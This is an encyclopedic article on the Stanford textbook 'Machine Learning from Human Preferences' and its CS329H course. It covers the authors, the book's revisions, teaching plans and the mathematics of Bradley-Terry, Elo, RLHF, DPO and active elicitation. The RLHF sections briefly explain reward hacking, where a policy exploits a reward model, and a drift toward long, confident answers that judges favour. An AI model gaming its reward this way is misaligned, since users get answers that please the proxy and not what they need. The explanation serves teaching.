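# Machine Learning from Human Preferences, the open Stanford textbook for CS329H

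## The book, its authors, its versions and its use at Stanford

*Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) is a free online textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, three researchers at Stanford University. It teaches how to infer what people want from the choices they make, and how to build machine learning systems that act on the result. The book grew out of CS329H, a Stanford graduate course of the same name. It collects methods that statisticians, psychologists, economists and computer scientists developed mostly independently. These methods are best known for training chatbots, but the same mathematics is also used to rank chess players and to choose the next question in an adaptive exam.

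Truong, Haupt and Koyejo wrote the book for researchers, practitioners and students who want to bring people's judgements into machine learning. At the start of the introduction they ask only for basic probability and statistics, but they later add linear algebra, the fundamentals of machine learning and, for the code examples, some Python. The longer list is more realistic, because the second chapter already uses gradients of likelihoods and sampling from Bayesian posteriors. For readers with gaps in this background, they recommend four other textbooks, including Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* and, for the chapters on groups, Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*.

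### Two chatbot answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the chatbot writes two answers. Answer A gives four short steps and a warning against hot water. Answer B is a page long, opens with sympathy and puts the same advice in the middle. Someone a company pays to judge such answers reads both and picks A. The record of that pick is a pairwise comparison. It shows only that A beat B, without a score or a reason.

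Comparisons are useful because people can often say which of two things is better more reliably than they can score either one out of ten. Also, for many qualities, nobody can write down the rule in advance. In the lecture slides *Introduction*, Koyejo gives the example of what it means to be funny.

Choice theorists suppose that each answer has a utility, a number for how much the judge values it. Researchers can't observe this number, so they infer it from the judge's choices. If A's utility is far higher than B's, the judge will pick A almost every time. If the two are close, the same judge will pick each about half the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both utilities changes nothing. A choice model is a formula that uses these utilities to give the probability of each pick. The book centres on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952.

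Developers can't pay people to judge every answer a chatbot will ever give. Instead, they collect many comparisons (usually 10,000 to 100,000 or more, according to the book's slides on *Learning*) and use them to train a reward model. This second model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, and it is fitted so that the answers people preferred score higher. It can then score answers that no human has judged, such as answers to a new question about candle wax.

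The book's *Glossary* describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. Developers collect comparisons of a language model's outputs, train a reward model on those comparisons, and then use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

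In the carpet example, judges may not always pick the answer that they, or the carpet's owner, wanted. Koyejo's slides list length and an authoritative tone among the things that sway human judges. If enough judges reward answers for being long and confident, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the chatbot will drift towards answer B.

### The authors

Koyejo, a computer scientist, had worked on learning from comparisons well before the course existed, in a line of research called metric elicitation. A researcher shows someone two classifiers, asks which one makes the more acceptable mistakes, and infers from a series of answers how that person trades one kind of error against another. A doctor, for instance, might accept many false alarms to avoid one missed tumour. Koyejo published several papers on the method with Gaurush Hiranandani and others between 2019 and 2022, and Stanford's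 2023 schedule for CS329H lists four of them as the recommended reading for one session.

Truong is a doctoral student under Koyejo and Nick Haber. Truong's curriculum vitae describes a programme of "AI Measurement Sciences", which applies measurement theory and probabilistic machine learning to the testing of AI systems. This work is closely connected to preferences because the Rasch model, which psychometricians have long used to calculate the chance that a student answers a test item correctly, has the same mathematical form as the Bradley-Terry model. Truong's *Research* page also lists a 2023 workshop paper, written with Koyejo and two colleagues, on a probabilistic reward model for exploring what people prefer.

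Haupt brings expertise in economics and, according to the Foresight Institute, is a postdoctoral fellow with a joint appointment in Stanford's economics and computer science departments, advised by Koyejo and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Haupt studies how to elicit and combine human preferences in machine learning systems, and the privacy, competition and consumer protection questions this raises. Before completing a doctorate at MIT in February 2025, Haupt earned master's degrees in mathematics and economics at Bonn. Haupt has also worked with the European Union and the US Federal Trade Commission, and taught high school mathematics and computer science, according to Stanford Data Science. The textbook's introduction credits no chapter to any one author, though Haupt's background fits the chapters on voting and mechanism design, and Truong's fits those on measurement.

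The book's citation entry is Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, Stanford University, 2025, and its field for a permanent identifier is empty. Truong's *Research* page lists the same book as a living textbook dated 2026. The text has changed a good deal, so citations of a particular formula or section should include the date it was read.

### From student notes to a living textbook

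The book began as course notes that CS329H students wrote in autumn 2023. They took turns as scribes, writing up the sessions under a procedure much like academic peer review. For the 2 October lecture on models of human preference, the scribes' write-up was due on 16 October, feedback on 23 October, and the scribes' rebuttal on 30 October. In the acknowledgments, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo trace the book to the lecture notes of 2023 and 2024 and thank 25 people for early contributions and feedback.

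By autumn 2024 students could read the textbook online. Koyejo's *Introduction* slides directed them to a copy on Truong's personal pages at Stanford's AI laboratory, where Chapter 2 covered choice models. The list of slide decks that Koyejo and Truong (2024) posted in *CS329H* uses the same numbering, with active learning and metric elicitation under 3 and methods for acting on preferences under 4. The preface came later and is dated May 2025.

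As of August 2026, the contents page listed seven chapters in three parts. The first part has one chapter, Foundations, which covers models of choice. The second has three: Learning, on estimating utilities from data; Elicitation, on choosing which questions to ask, using Fisher information (a measure of how much an answer should reveal); and Decisions, on acting while still unsure what people want. The third part, on society, contains Aggregation, Whose? and a short Conclusion.

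The numbering had changed again by November 2026, when the chapter on decisions was Chapter 3 and had a new title, *Action*. Its opening still refers to Chapter 3 as the earlier chapter on collecting data, and its lecture plan still cites Sections 4.1 to 4.7. The authors may be folding *Elicitation* into *Learning* to match their teaching. According to Stanford University's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026), the autumn 2026 course had five units, Foundation, Learning, Action, Inversion and Aggregation, and the sessions on experimental design and active elicitation were both in Learning. If the book follows the course, the inversion problem (that behaviour can mislead about what people want) would get its own chapter. In June 2026 it was still one section of *Aggregation*, which was then Chapter 5. This reorganisation is inferred from one renamed chapter and a syllabus,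 and what would happen to *Whose?* is unclear.

Other parts of the material still reflect older arrangements. The slides for *Learning* are headed "Chapter 2", but they open with a reminder that Chapter 2 established the models, and they place active learning in Chapter 4. In *Aggregation*, the lecture plan is one section ahead of the text for much of the chapter. For example, it lists the inversion problem under Section 5.8, which covers privacy in the text.

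| Subject | Slide list, autumn 2024 | Old references in the *Learning* slides | Contents page, August 2026 | *Action*, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of choice | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Estimating utilities | no separate deck | 3 (implied) | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing questions | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 (in the text) |
| Acting on preferences | 4 | none | 4 | 3 (in the heading) |

None of this affects the mathematics, but it makes a bare chapter number nearly useless as a reference.

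### Teaching from the book

The book comes with fairly extensive materials for instructors. *Teaching Materials* offers slide decks for the introduction and each of the first six chapters, and four problem sets, on Foundations, Learning, Elicitation and Decisions. Aggregation and Whose? have no problem set of their own. The chapters include exercises at three levels of difficulty, discussion questions and quick self-tests for students. Instructors also get a list of learning outcomes and a lecture plan timed to the minute.

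Warning boxes mark the assumptions a method depends on. One in *Action* concerns the assumption that people's tastes stay fixed while a system learns them. When tastes drift, the standard performance guarantees no longer hold, and the authors suggest remedies such as giving old observations less weight. They ask instructors to treat the warning boxes as core material because, they say, students need to know when a model fails as much as when it works.

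The authors suggest four routes through the book:

- Practitioners and applied AI courses take Foundations, Learning and Decisions.
- Readers who already know discrete choice, the branch of economics that models how people pick among options, skim Foundations and study Learning and Decisions.
- Readers with a strong machine learning background take Learning, Elicitation and Decisions.
- Courses on computation and society take Foundations, Aggregation and Whose?.

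The routes do not quite match the authors' description of the book. The authors call Foundations part of every route, but the machine learning route starts after it. More seriously, only the society route includes Aggregation or Whose?, although the authors single out Whose? in the *Conclusion* as a distinctive feature of the book. An engineer who followed the advice for practitioners exactly could miss the chapters on what to do when people disagree.

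The suggested pacing has the same emphasis. For a ten-week quarter, the authors allot two weeks each to Foundations and Learning, one and a half to Elicitation, two and a half to Decisions, and one each to Whose? and Aggregation. One week is tight for Aggregation, because its plan calls for four 50-minute lectures (200 minutes) plus a discussion section, while a week of CS329H in 2026 had two 80-minute meetings (160 minutes). A fifteen-week semester allows more time. Instructors can also skip the optional sections of Foundations that go beyond the Bradley-Terry model and the optional reinforcement learning theory in Decisions.

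### CS329H from 2023 to 2026

Koyejo's (2023) slides, also titled *Introduction*, show that Koyejo taught the course in autumn 2023. It was close to a research seminar, with only three ordinary lectures in 19 sessions. Students presented papers in seven sessions, on subjects from human biases to bandits. Visitors spoke in eight others, including the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh and Nathan Lambert, then at the AI company Hugging Face, who spoke on RLHF for language models. The term ended with a poster session.

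The 2024 course, under Koyejo and Truong, was more conventional. Stanford's schedule for that autumn lists an introduction, nine lectures, four homework assignments, a final project and only two student-led discussions. Seven guests spoke, including Colin Megill of Polis, a platform that maps opinion in large groups. The lecture on social choice, the theory of how groups turn individual rankings into one decision, came in the third week, before the methods for learning preferences. In the book and the 2026 course, social choice comes near the end.

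Less is on record about 2025. Truong's curriculum vitae dates the course "Fall'23-25", and Stanford's course catalogue in May 2026 listed CS329H among Koyejo's autumn courses, probably for the 2025–26 academic year. Truong's *Services* page lists the role of teaching fellow for every year from 2023 to 2026. Judging by the earlier years, Koyejo was probably the instructor again in 2026. Haupt was one of seven guest lecturers that autumn.

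The 2026 course had 18 sessions between 23 September and 30 November. Most of them followed the book, but the Inversion unit included one session on style control, which tries to separate the substance of an answer from its presentation, and another on people's limited capacity to reason about their choices. Homework no longer counted toward the grade. A project counted for 50%, three closed-book written quizzes for 30% and two 12-minute oral exams for 20%. Students also had eight weekly 15-minute interviews with an AI system. These earned no marks, but missing three lowered a student's result by half a grade, and missing five lowered it by a full grade. Attendance was compulsory from 12 October, and students with ten unexcused absences failed the course.

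For the project, students wrote a pre-analysis plan before running their experiments, then a paper of at most eight pages and code that someone else could run. They could use any generative AI tool if they submitted three short statements, covering integrity, their use of AI and the possible impact of the work. Students who omitted one lost 10% of the course grade. Course staff said they would not use generative AI for grading but might use it for feedback. They gave no reason for the new exams, though it is harder to use a chatbot in a closed-book quiz or a live conversation than on a problem set.

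Truong, Haupt and Koyejo hope for readers beyond Stanford and present the slides and problem sets as material for other instructors to adapt. Truong's curriculum vitae lists a public source repository, stair-lab/mlhp, but the book's introduction states no licence, so an instructor who wants to modify the text should clarify the terms first. Searches for the book's title turned up no syllabus from another university that assigns it and no published review. This is weak evidence that the book isn't used elsewhere, since instructors can use a free online book without leaving a public record, but the only documented use so far is at Stanford.

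## How the book gets from human choices to a trained language model

The technical core of the book is a single argument that starts with a model of how people choose and ends with a formula for training a chatbot. Most of the steps are algebra, but a few are assumptions about people.

### Utility plus noise

People don't always make the same choice twice, and choice theorists account for this with a random utility model. When someone considers option A, its appeal at that moment is V_A + ε_A, where V_A is the stable utility and ε_A is random noise that covers mood, attention and anything else the researcher can't see. The person picks the option with the highest total. In the course slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo equates this utility with what reinforcement learning researchers call reward.

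The chance of each choice depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose every option's noise is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail. The chance that B's total falls below some value u is then exp(−e^(−(u − V_B))). To find the chance that A wins, multiply this by the probability density of A's total at u, and integrate over all u. The exponentials combine, and the result is:

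P(A over B) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B)) = σ(V_A − V_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. A utility gap of 1 means that A wins 73.1% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88.1%. With three or more options, the same calculation gives the logit form, in which each option's share is proportional to e^V.

The Gumbel distribution is convenient, but it also has a theoretical basis. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a 1967 derivation in which a sensation comes from many small stimuli. The noise is typically Gumbel if people respond to the strongest stimulus and normal if they respond to the average, and the normal case gives the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model. The paper reports that the two fitted models are usually very similar, so the choice rarely matters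 much in practice.

### Pork before chess

In the *Conclusion*, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo mistakenly write that the Bradley-Terry model was introduced in 1952 to rank chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry were working on taste tests. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalled that the interest arose from "sensory difference testing", and the small example in the 1952 paper concerned roast pork from hogs on three different diets. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already published the same model for chess in the late 1920s (Bradley dates the paper to 1929, Hamilton and colleagues to 1928), and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently.

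The history also helps explain why researchers ask for comparisons instead of scores. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, quoted two food researchers who called numerical scoring a "rubber yardstick". They had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples' scores shrink when tasters also received a third, better sample.

Chatbot developers now face a problem that already appeared in the pork example, where pooling two tasters' choices hid their disagreement. Each taster made 15 comparisons, and each diet appeared in ten of them. The first taster preferred the first diet only once and each of the other two seven times. The second taster preferred the first diet seven times, the second five times and the third three times. The pooled totals of 8, 12 and 10 wins suggest mild approval of the second diet but don't show how sharply the tasters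 disagreed about the first.

### When a third option changes the odds

In the logit form, the odds of A against B are e^(V_A) / e^(V_B), regardless of the other options. This property, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), greatly reduces the data needed. Fifty responses form 1,225 pairs, but the model describes them all with 49 free numbers, because one of the 50 utilities can be fixed at zero. IIA also lets researchers break a long ranking into pairs without losing information, as the lecture notes *Preferences and How to Learn Them* point out.

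In the standard counterexample, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. All three options have the same utility in the logit model, so it gives each a third of the commuters. But the new bus gives nobody a reason to stop driving, so the car should keep its half and each bus should get a quarter. The model fails because it treats the noise for the two buses as independent, when anyone who dislikes one bus today will also dislike the other.

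IIA can also fail for a group even when it holds for every member. Suppose half of all readers prefer A, the short answer about the wine stain, to B, the page-long one, at odds of 9 to 1, and the other half prefer B at the same odds. Overall, the answers tie. If we add C, another long answer that every reader values exactly as much as B, and each reader follows the logit form, A gets 43.5% of the choices and B and C get 28.2% each. The odds of A against B have moved from even to about 1.5 to 1.

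This would not show up in pairwise data. A, B and C tie in every head-to-head comparison, so a Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly by giving all three the same utility. It then wrongly predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time when all three are offered together. So a good fit to pairwise data is weak evidence that the judges share the same tastes.

Truong, Haupt and Koyejo make IIA a central theme of *Foundations* and acknowledge in the *Conclusion* that it fails systematically when tastes differ. Economists have several models that relax it, listed in the documentation for the statistics package Stata. One is nested logit, which groups similar options such as the two buses. Most reward models for chatbots still use the simpler formula.

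### Fitting the utilities

The next step is to find the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each comparison of A and B, let y be 1 if A won and 0 if B won, and let p = σ(V_A − V_B) be the model's prediction. The comparison contributes

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood. The derivative of this expression with respect to V_A is y − p, and with respect to V_B it is −(y − p). The gradient for any option is therefore the sum of its surprises, meaning how much better or worse it did than predicted. At the best fit these sum to zero, so each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

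Bradley gives an example with 372 comparisons of four versions of a food product. Tasters compared the third and fourth versions with the first and second, but never with each other. The fitted model estimates a probability of about 62% that a taster would prefer the third to the fourth. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model, and Bradley found that it usually fitted food data well. When it didn't, one product often had a characteristic that the others lacked. This is a reason for caution in applying the model to chatbot answers, which can differ in tone, length and accuracy at the same time.

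The log-likelihood is concave (it has no false peaks) for any set of comparisons, though the book's slides on *Learning* give as a condition that a chain of comparisons connects all the options. Without such a chain, the data can't place separate groups of options on one scale. Even with one, if a response has won every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its utility goes to infinity, so it has no finite estimate. The usual remedy, which the slides also cover, is to subtract a penalty of (λ/2) × ΣV² from the log-likelihood, which pulls extreme utilities towards zero.

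### Elo as one step of learning

Refitting the whole model after every comparison is expensive. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, uses only the latest result:

V_A ← V_A + η(y − p)

V_B ← V_B − η(y − p)

Chess players call the step size η the K-factor. Since y − p is the gradient for one comparison, an Elo update is one step of stochastic gradient ascent, which improves a fit by following the gradient for one data point at a time.

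If A has a utility of 1 and B has a utility of 0, the model gives A a 73.1% chance of winning. The step size in this example is 0.1.

| Result | Surprise for A (y − p) | New utility of A | New utility of B | New chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins, as expected | +0.269 | 1.027 | −0.027 | 74.2% |
| B wins, an upset | −0.731 | 0.927 | 0.073 | 70.1% |

The upset moves the utilities almost three times as far as the expected result. If 1 and 0 are the true values, the frequent small gains and rare large losses cancel on average. But with a fixed step size the ratings never settle, because every result moves them. They also depend on the order of the results. Both properties are useful for tracking a chess player who is improving, but they are a nuisance when someone wants a stable ranking of fixed models. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) warn that Elo often gives inconsistent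 and unstable rankings of language models.

The slides give Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, as an application of Elo. Arena, the organisation behind the site, says it uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the chatbots' strength. The two methods are closely related, but unlike Elo ratings, a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes at once does not depend on their order.

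### From a table of utilities to a policy

So far, each option has had its own number in a table. To cover answers that nobody has judged, the reward model replaces the table with a neural network r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response. Developers train it on pairs in which people preferred one response, y_w, to another, y_l, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This is the Bradley-Terry likelihood again, with the sign reversed. If the network scores the winner at 1 and the loser at 0, the loss is 0.31, and if it reverses those scores, the loss is 1.31. Unlike in Elo, each update changes the network's weights and therefore the scores of many other answers, so a quirk in the judgements can spread to them.

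RLHF then trains a policy π, the language model itself, to score well without moving too far from a reference policy π_ref. *Action* gives the objective as

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. Without this penalty, training could push the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly, a problem known as reward hacking. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started.

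The *Glossary* names proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the usual training algorithm for this step. PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update. It also needs a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. The critic is typically as large as the policy, so it roughly doubles the number of parameters.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that developers can skip the separate reward model. The derivation begins with the policy that maximises the RLHF objective for a given reward:

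π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) normalises the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This policy is optimal because the objective for any policy π can be written as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π_opt. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo set this step as an advanced exercise in *Action*.

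The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But it can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it. Replacing π_opt with the policy in training, π, gives the DPO loss:

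−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The normalising terms cancel because people compared two answers to the same question. If they had compared an answer about wine stains with an answer about tax, the terms would differ and stay in the formula.

A trained policy can amplify the majority in human opinion. Suppose people prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by e^10, or about 22,000, so a modest majority among the judges becomes near-certainty in the output. With β at 1, the factor is only 2.7. The human data don't determine β, so the developer decides how far to amplify the majority.

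DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO and related methods generate new responses during training. The derivation shows that the two approaches share an ideal solution, but not that they will reach the same policy from limited data.

An optional section of *Action* covers the reinforcement learning behind these methods. It treats each token as an action and derives the policy gradient theorem, which leads to making sampled actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed, minus a baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) computes its baseline without a critic. It samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. *Action* adds that with two responses the result is proportional to the difference in reward, but the formula doesn't support this. For two numbers,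 the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the response with the higher reward always gets +1 and the other −1, whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10.

### A simulated test

The slides on *Learning* include a simulated case study called "LLM Preference Learning". It uses 50 simulated responses, each described by eight numbers and given a true utility that is a linear function of those numbers. It tests maximum likelihood, Bayesian estimation (which also reports uncertainty) and Elo on 200 simulated comparisons with 10% label noise. All three methods recovered utilities that correlated with the true ones.

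This is a reasonable check of the code and the mathematics. It also shows that sparse data can be enough, since each response appears in only eight comparisons on average and the 200 comparisons cover at most 16% of the possible pairs.

*Machine Learning from Human Preferences* also describes the setup as mimicking the characteristics of production RLHF data, which is an overstatement. If the noise reverses a random tenth of the labels, a response that should win 90% of the time will win 82%. The better response still wins more often, so the test's design preserves the correct order. Human errors are often systematic. If judges favour long answers, the bias enters every comparison that involves a long answer, and more data only makes the wrong estimate more precise. The simulated judges also share one fixed utility, so the test doesn't cover what happens when real annotators disagree, tire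 or change their minds. Testing that would require human judgements and some independent measure of what the judges wanted.

### Comparison with Lambert's RLHF book

The closest alternative is *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a free online book by Nathan Lambert, who has led post-training (the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant) at the Allen Institute for AI. It covers the standard RLHF recipe and the broader set of techniques that grew around it. Lambert's book is the better guide to building a system, but Truong, Haupt and Koyejo go much further into where the choice model comes from and when it fails.

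Lambert is also more sceptical that one number can represent what people want. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising a single utility. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert argues that essentially none of these axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular.

Circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, are not strong evidence against the Bradley-Terry model on their own, because it predicts that people will sometimes contradict themselves. If three answers are equally good and someone judges each pair independently, the three judgements will form a circle, in one direction or the other, a quarter of the time. Circles that recur in the same direction would be a problem for the model, as would drift and framing, because it accounts for neither.

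The gaps in the Stanford book are mostly practical. Its *Glossary* has no entry for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example answers, usually before they collect any comparisons. It also has no entry for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. An older copy of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* already compared these with models that score only the outcome.

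The largest omission is training on rewards that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes using GRPO with rule-based rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. *Action* presents GRPO only with a reward model learned from human comparisons. This fits a book about human preferences, but it leaves out the setting in which GRPO became best known.

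## How the book decides what to ask and what to do

Fitting utilities requires comparisons, so someone first has to decide which pairs to show people. A deployed system often also has to act while the answers are still coming in. In *Action*, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo treat these as different tasks. A researcher measuring preferences wants to reduce uncertainty and cares only about the accuracy of the final estimate. Someone running a service has to manage uncertainty, because every poor answer along the way goes to a real user. In the carpet stain example, a researcher might show judges two mediocre answers if the choice would settle how much they care about length. A chatbot with a customer should usually give the best answer it has.

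### How much one answer reveals

Let θ be the unknown utility gap between two options, so that a person picks the first with probability p = σ(θ). As in the fitting step, the first derivative of the log-likelihood is the surprise, y − p. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p). Fisher information is the average of the second derivative with the sign reversed, so one answer carries

I(θ) = p(1 − p).

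Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. The sharper the curve, the fewer values of θ remain plausible. The variance of any unbiased estimate of θ is at least 1 divided by the total information.

A question with two equally likely answers (p = 0.5) gives information of 0.25, while one that people answer 90–10 (p = 0.9) gives only 0.09. A hundred evenly balanced questions can bring the standard error down to 0.2 at best, and matching that with 90–10 questions takes 278. Adaptive exams also choose the most evenly balanced question, by giving a student the item whose difficulty is closest to the student's estimated ability.

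The rule is slightly circular because p depends on the utilities the researcher is trying to learn. The researcher usually computes p from the current estimates and updates them after each answer.

### Questions with several dimensions

Suppose a judge's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as length and warmth, and the weights are unknown. For any pair of answers, let x be the vector of differences between their features, and let p be the probability that the judge prefers the first answer. One comparison contributes the information matrix p(1 − p) x xᵀ. This matrix provides information about the weights only along the direction of x, so comparing two answers of equal length provides no information about the judge's taste for length.

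There is no single way to rank matrices, so in the slides on *Elicitation* the authors give three criteria:

- An A-optimal design minimises the trace of the inverse information matrix, which amounts to minimising the average variance of the weights.
- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that this shrinks the volume of the confidence ellipsoid, the region of plausible weights.
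- An E-optimal design maximises the smallest eigenvalue, which improves precision in the direction where it is worst.

The book relies mostly on the D-optimal criterion, because the gain from one more question has a simple form:

log(1 + w xᵀΣx)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights, which describes the uncertainty left after the answers so far, and xᵀ is x written as a row. xᵀΣx is the current variance of the utility gap for this pair. A question therefore scores well if the result is expected to be close and the gap is still uncertain.

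These two conditions can conflict. Suppose the weight on length has variance 1 and the weight on warmth has variance 0.1. A length question expected to split 90–10 has a gain of log(1 + 0.09 × 1) = 0.086. An evenly balanced warmth question has a less predictable outcome, but its gain is log(1 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 0.025, less than a third as much. Asking the length question lowers the variance for length to about 0.92, so repeating it would gain a little less. This reduction leads D-optimal selection to favour variety.

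*Dual Active Learning* points out that some earlier designs left out w and so are not guaranteed to be optimal. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, deliberately make a similar simplification. They plan their questions before they have any answers, so they treat all options as equally likely, which sets every w to 0.25 for pairs. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend optimal designs from pairs to longer lists.

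### Metric elicitation

Koyejo's own research applies careful questioning to classifiers. Koyejo, in *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, shows students three of them. The first has 90% false positives and 5% false negatives, the second 50% and 1%, and the third 10% and 20%. In cancer diagnosis a false negative can be fatal, which favours the second. In predicting who will reoffend, a false positive can keep someone in prison unjustly, which favours the third. (The slide also gives accuracies of 94.1%, 89.6% and 80.1%, which don't fit a single test set. The first and third imply that 99% of cases are positive, and the second classifier would then be about 98.5% accurate.)

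Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, turned this choice into a search. They assume an expert scores a classifier as a × TP + b × TN, where TP and TN are the shares of all cases that are true positives and true negatives. Only the ratio of a to b matters, so one angle between 0 and 90 degrees describes the trade-off. For each angle, the best classifier predicts "positive" when the probability of a positive is at least b / (a + b). An expert who values true positives three times as much as true negatives should use a threshold of 25%. As the angle changes, these classifiers trace a curve along which the expert's score rises to a single peak and then falls.

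At each step, the algorithm divides the remaining range of angles into four equal parts, which gives five classifiers. The expert compares each one with its neighbour, and the algorithm keeps the half of the range that contains the peak. This binary search therefore takes four questions per step. Narrowing the range to 0.02 radians, about one degree, takes seven steps and 28 questions. Halving the tolerance ε takes only four more questions, so the number of questions grows as log(1/ε), and Hiranandani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this rate. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) cuts the number to at most three per step. Its sessions with human subjects stop at 0.05 radians, which takes at most 15 questions.

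This efficiency depends on strong assumptions. The expert must care only about the rates of correct and incorrect predictions and must weigh them linearly, although an extension covers ratios such as the F-measure. The researcher needs a good estimate of each case's probability of being positive, a requirement listed in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022). The cases must not bunch together at one probability. The expert must also answer correctly unless two classifiers are almost equally good.

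The last assumption matters most. The *Elicitation* slides state that the search works under noise "with probabilistic oracle responses", but the 2018 proof covers a narrower case. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes choose the worse option even when the gap is large, and one such mistake can make the algorithm discard the half that contains the right answer. The slides also call the search exponentially better than general estimation in two dimensions, which needs on the order of 1/ε² questions, but much of that advantage comes from comparing nearly noiseless answers with noisy ones. In the original tests on synthetic data, Hiranandani and colleagues recovered all eight linear metrics to within 0.01, but with a simulated expert.

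### Active DPO

A language model has far too many parameters for a full information matrix, so Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, work only with the last layer. They assume the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to exp(φ(x, y)ᵀθ), where φ is the vector of last-layer features and θ holds their weights. The DPO loss then looks almost like logistic regression. Each comparison contributes β² p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ, where Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features. Apart from β², this is the information matrix from the example about length and warmth.

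Their algorithm, ADPO, starts with a pool of prompts that each have two candidate responses. In every round, it refits θ to the answers so far, calculates the D-optimal gain for each remaining pair and sends the pair with the largest gain to a person. Developers then train the language model with DPO on the selected pairs. To save computation in their experiments, Kveton and colleagues refit θ only when the number of answers had doubled, and considered only 256 random pairs in each round.

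A second version, ADPO+, picks a training subset from pairs that people have already labelled. This saves computing time but no annotation. The textbook's slides wrongly describe ADPO+ as selecting from unlabelled pairs.

Kveton and colleagues report that both versions performed well, with log-linear policies and with large language models. They also prove that, with high probability, the largest log-odds error for any pair in the pool shrinks as d/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers. Collecting four times as many answers therefore roughly halves the bound. A log-odds error of 0.4 shifts a predicted preference by at most 10 percentage points.

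The slides present the same rate as a bound on the distance between the estimated and true θ, which is a stronger claim. If some feature never differs within a pair in the pool, the log-odds can be right for every pair while the weight on that feature remains unknown. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also describes the guarantee as applying to logit error.

The proof assumes bounded features and weights, and a pool diverse enough that the best unused pair is always about as informative as any pair already used. It also assumes the features are fixed, so the bound doesn't apply when developers train the whole network, which changes the features.

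### The claim of an 80% saving

The *Elicitation* slides open by claiming, without a source, that "strategically chosen comparisons can save 80% of annotation cost". For this to be true, each chosen comparison would have to provide as much information as five random ones. If the whole saving came from choosing comparisons with a higher p(1 − p), one answer would have to be preferred about 95% of the time in a typical random comparison. This is possible in a pool that mostly pairs good answers with terrible ones, but less likely when both answers come from the same capable model.

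The closest figure elsewhere in the slides is for pretrained representations, which let robots learn from five to ten times fewer demonstrations. Five times fewer is an 80% reduction, but it comes from a better starting model, not from choosing which questions to ask.

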